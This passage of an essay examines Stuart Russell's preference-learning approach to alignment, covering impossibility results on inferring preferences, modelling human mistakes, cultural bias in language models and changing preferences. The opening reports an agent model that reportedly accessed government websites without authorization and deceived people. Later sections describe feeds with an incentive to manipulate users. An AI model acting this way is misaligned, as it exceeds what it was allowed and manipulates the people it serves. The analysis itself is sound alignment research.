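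Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called this a delay, but quoted Jain as saying the version "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain said the version had become more persistent, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI has since released a later model, which it presented in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

GPT-6.1 Astra is very unlikely to have behaved this way because it had never learned that people dislike being deceived, since many novels would have taught it that. A more plausible explanation is that its training rewarded finishing tasks more reliably than it rewarded asking first, though Jain's remarks don't settle this. Either way, it failed at the behaviour Russell's design is meant to secure, and a better grasp of human preferences would probably not have fixed that.

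The episode also bears on Hanson's advice to wait. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, Hanson likened Russell's warnings to warning people about nuclear weapons in the year 1500. Six years later, Beaumont reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed government websites without authorization, and that the company had then paused training its most advanced models until it had additional safeguards.

Russell said of the decision, "I think it's about time", according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same interview, adds that Russell regrets introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014, because people now think the only solution is a machine that is perfectly aligned with them and knows exactly what they want. He considers that unattainable. He also called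 for governments to certify models before release, as they do with passenger aircraft.

Russell still thinks machines can learn what people want from the human record. He already doubted in 2020 that machines would ever have enough information to predict people's preferences fully, and his design relies on them treating what they have as incomplete. In September 2026 he said on a podcast, as quoted in *Lessons from Stuart Russell*, that people provide evidence about the future they want whenever they make choices. He now spends less time on how much machines could learn and more on what companies should have to prove before releasing them.

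### Whose preferences are in the record

After Russell's TED talk, the host, Chris Anderson, asked whether a machine might rewrite its own programming as it learned more. In his answer, Russell himself brought up the bias in books, saying they are mostly about kings, princes and elite white men doing things. He said a well-designed machine would account for this when interpreting the evidence.

A machine can partly correct for groups that wrote little by giving their writing more weight, as pollsters do with underrepresented groups. If a group makes up 20% of the population but wrote 1% of the books, the machine can give each of its books twenty times the weight. The estimate will be noisy because it depends on few authors, and those authors may not be typical of the group. For people who left no writing, there is nothing to reweight, and the machine has to rely on what others wrote about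 them.

In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024), Yan Tao and colleagues asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, questions from large international surveys of values and compared their answers with those of people in 107 countries and territories. By default, all five models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

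The researchers then told the models to answer as a person from a particular country would. With GPT-4 and the later models, this brought the answers closer to the real ones for 71–81% of countries and territories. This partly supports Russell, because the models had learned more about other people's values than their default answers showed. But someone had to tell them whose values to consider, and for the other 19–29% of places, telling them didn't help. A user in one of those places would have to notice that the assistant had misjudged what they wanted, and the assistant would have to accept the correction. These models are more than two years old, and newer ones may do better.

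## When choices do not show what people want

Correcting the bias in the written record would not be enough, because people in every group do things that don't show what they want. One example is the bribe-taking passport official in Russell's TED talk (transcribed by VoiceTube), who has a family to feed. Russell says a machine that understood the official would just help him send his children to school.

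But the bribe alone doesn't show that he wants the money for school fees. A greedy official would take it too, and so would one who feared what his boss would do if he refused. These three officials need different kinds of help.

More evidence could settle this. If he stops taking bribes once his youngest child has left school, he probably wasn't just greedy. If he takes them only when his boss is watching, he is probably afraid. In principle, a machine that observed someone in enough different situations could rule out most of the wrong explanations if it also had information on how well that person's actions served their aims, but it usually lacks that information.

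### Lee Sedol's losing move

Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, lost a match in 2016 to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program. Russell pointed out in the talk that Lee made a move that lost the game, but that this doesn't mean he wanted to lose. At least three explanations fit the move. Lee may be a fallible player who wanted to win, a perfect player who wanted to lose, or a player who wanted to win but reliably picks the worst move.

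The rest of Lee's career rules out only some explanations. He won most of his games, so he can't be a perfect player who always wants to lose, or someone who wants to win but always picks the worst move. But he could still be someone who wants to lose and is bad at it, usually picking moves that win and only occasionally playing one that loses.

Suppose Lee always has one good move and one bad move, and plays the good one 90% of the time. Robbie gives a 50% probability to each of two explanations. In one, Lee wants to win and picks the right move for his purposes 90% of the time. In the other, he wants to lose and picks the wrong move for his purposes 90% of the time. Both explanations predict a good move with 90% probability, so Robbie will still give each of them 50% after a million moves, whatever Lee plays. Unlike in the 12-cent example, where Robbie had ruled out the truth at the start,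 it is considering the true explanation here but can't identify it from the evidence.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, plus a planner, which turns those wants into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour.

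The theorem assumes the machine already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data about the person's behavior cannot help. Whatever the machine decides to do, some reward function that fits everything it knows would make that decision at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. An explanation that fits must be enough to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. Some absurd explanations are hardly longer than that, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, or that at every moment they want to do exactly what they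 are doing and do it perfectly.

We can't tell the two Lees apart by choosing the simpler explanation either. To turn the Lee who wants to win into the Lee who wants to lose, you put one minus sign in front of his reward function and another in his planner, which adds almost nothing to the program's length. Someone could invent a programming language that made the right answer very short only if they already knew that answer.

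Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how people go wrong in each situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but the result about the two Lees doesn't depend on it.

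Asking Lee what he wanted doesn't get around the theorem, because his answer is also something he does. Still, nobody seriously thinks he wanted to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they make mistakes, and that observation alone can't supply these assumptions. They hope a machine could start with a few of them and infer the rest from data.

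The human record is more useful than a bare log of moves because it also contains a huge number of judgments about other people's mistakes, including Go commentaries that call a losing move a blunder. A machine that trusts the commentators will correctly infer that Lee Sedol wanted to win, even when he played a losing move. It is also an assumption that the commentators are right, but a reasonable one in this case.

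People sometimes disagree about whether a choice is a mistake. If someone smokes for thirty years while saying they want to quit, some people will say the smoking shows what they really want, and others will say addiction stops them from doing what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A machine could learn both views from books without learning which one to act on.

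Looking at how someone reaches a decision might help show what they want. In an example from the same paper, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but her opponent Bob is betting as if his were even stronger. She calls his bet. She might want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she might want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. These opposite motives lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, you could check whether she had used the cards or Bob's behaviour. For a human Alice, you would first need to know which brain activity represented the cards and which represented Bob's behaviour.

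### The model of mistakes

In his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible series of observations. The "easy" problem was to work out from this table, even approximately, what the person wants, and he considered it wide open.

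Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to make machines good at predicting people, which has largely happened. But a perfect prediction of Lee's next move only lets a machine play as well as Lee. To help him play better, it has to identify his mistakes, and more accurate prediction doesn't make that possible, because his blunders are as much a part of his behaviour as his best moves. So Christiano thinks modelling mistakes is the main part of the problem. A crude model of mistakes may be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

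Russell said in the TED talk that a machine has to infer what Lee wants from his moves, using a model of human cognition that includes the limits on how much he can calculate. He said this model would be very complicated, but that researchers could work on it. Christiano doubts that describing how people fall short of their goals would be any easier than describing all of their behaviour.

One way to build such a model is to treat mistakes as the result of using limited mental resources sensibly. For instance, people act out of habit because planning everything afresh would take too long. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest that this approach may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found. It would also let a machine give more weight to decisions people made after longer thought.

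Lee's case shows how this could work. Suppose he plays better when he has more time. If thinking longer generally brings people closer to what they want, then Lee wants to win. If he wanted to lose, he would have to get worse at losing the longer he thought. No data can rule that out, but the assumption about thinking does, and it seems safe for Go. It is less safe for someone who lies awake talking themselves into a bad decision. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the same approach and thought it would be extremely difficult in practice. They also objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

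### Learning the mistakes from data

Researchers have also tried to get machines to learn people's biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A machine that assumed the wrong bias, such as a weakness for short-term pleasure, might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. It might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

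They tested the idea on simulated people moving around small grids in search of rewards. Some of these people were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted by small rewards nearby, and half of them also chose their moves partly at random. A neural network learned how the simulated people planned, and the machine used it to work out what they wanted.

Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the network needed extra help. Shah and colleagues first trained one version on 7,000 examples that included what the person wanted. The other version started from the assumption that people plan perfectly, then adjusted to fit the behavior it observed. They scored each version by how much of the available reward a machine could collect by acting on the preferences it had inferred. The two versions averaged 90% and 86%. The same kind of network averaged 80% when it assumed that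 people make random mistakes and 67% when it assumed that they make none. Without its starting assumption, the second version scored 3%.

The neural network planned poorly. For simulated people who made no mistakes, an exact calculation scored 98% and the first version only 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. Their detailed results look a little better for learning the biases. The exact calculation, which assumed nearly perfect planning, beat both learned versions for everyone who didn't act at random, but it scored only 9% for two of the six types who did. Better networks should have reduced the loss since 2019, but they can't remove the need for a starting assumption.

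*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, studies people who make mistakes because they are still learning. One example is someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers best. The machine sees what the person chooses but not how much they enjoy it.

Suppose first that the machine's only information about this person is that they eventually do almost as well as if they had always chosen their favourite. Then it can learn the favourite just by assuming that the latest choice is the best one. Its total error is at most slightly larger than the person's own. But it can't learn how the other options compare. Someone who always watches thrillers might dislike every other kind of film or like every kind equally, so if the thrillers run out, the machine has no basis for choosing what to offer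 instead.

Suppose the person never settles completely on one option but chooses better ones more often, in the same e<sup>Q</sup> pattern that RLSP assumed for Alice. As this person learns what they like, the machine can recover the value of every option from how often they choose it. If someone ends up watching thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and documentaries 10%, thrillers are worth about 1.25 units more to them than comedies (ln(70/20)), and comedies about 0.69 units more than documentaries (ln(20/10)). Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks towards zero under certain conditions, including that the person tries every option. They leave open whether the machine's predicted choice probabilities are also guaranteed to match the person's closely.

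The proof works because it assumes that people choose better options more often. If they chose worse options more often, the same 70%, 20% and 10% would mean that documentaries were their favourite. That is implausible for films, so the assumption does little harm there. But the e<sup>Q</sup> pattern is also an idealization, since following it exactly requires estimating the value of every option perfectly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave it to future work to model people with more realistic limits.

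### Preferences that change

The assumption so far has been that a person has fixed preferences for the machine to find. Russell's own example of social media suggests that this is often wrong. He argues in the book that an algorithm rewarded for clicks can get more of them by changing its users to make them more predictable, as well as by learning what they like, and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable (pp. 8–9).

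*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024), which Russell also co-wrote, gives a simple model of this. A feed can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. The first one is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one is worth +100. The total is zero after the second and positive from the third. If the feed's designers set it to maximize Bob's total satisfaction, judged by what he wants at each moment, over a long enough period, the best strategy is always to convert him.

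This shows that such a feed would have an incentive to change its users, but not that any real feed has succeeded in doing so. Making the feed look less far ahead would remove the incentive in Bob's case but create an incentive to show clickbait. A feed designed only to get the next click will show clickbait, which gradually destroys users' trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring algorithms that look further ahead.

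This also affects the evidence that Russell hopes machines will learn from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a machine that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product and concludes that they really like it. Similarly, some of the billions of recorded clicks may show only what a feed got people to do, rather than what they want.

Carroll and colleagues then ask whose preferences a machine should follow when someone changes. In their main example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to forget all that and order her some fast food. They compare eight possible rules and find problems with every one:

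- If the assistant always follows Alice's original preferences, she can never legitimately change her mind.
- If it follows her final preferences, it can talk her out of worrying about her health and count her contentment as a success.
- If it follows the preferences she would have developed without it, it can't help her improve on them.
- If it acts only when every possible version of Alice would be at least as well off as if it had done nothing, it will often do nothing at all.

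Following a person's original preferences can also make them miserable. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his original preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it. In the book, Russell calls changeable preferences a serious philosophical challenge (p. 189). They are a particular problem for his definition of a preference as the life you would pick after watching films of the alternatives, because Alice might pick one film before her assistant influences her and another afterwards.

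Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is a reason to stop using preferences as the standard. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons for acting, and sometimes adapt them to bad circumstances. Some choices may have no right answer even for the person making them, such as whether to stay poor in a democracy or move somewhere comfortable without political freedom. A machine that ranked these options for everyone would be inventing part of the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that if we judge machines only by whether they satisfy preferences, we can't distinguish one that respects people from one that shapes what they come to want.

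Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that machines meet standards suited to their role, and that everyone affected negotiate those standards. In their view, a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would. It should help with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, and let people's values develop without manipulating them. They argue that companies already do something like this when they ask raters whether a response is helpful or harmless, because the raters apply a standard rather than report what they personally want.

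This seems a better target for a system that will know someone for years. Russell's evidence is still useful, because a good assistant has to learn what each user prefers, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models already learn roughly what words like "helpful" mean from human writing. But before Alice's assistant orders the fast food, it has to make a difficult judgment about whether she changed her mind on her own or because of its soothing remarks about her health. Carroll and colleagues don't think anyone has a general rule for telling these apart.
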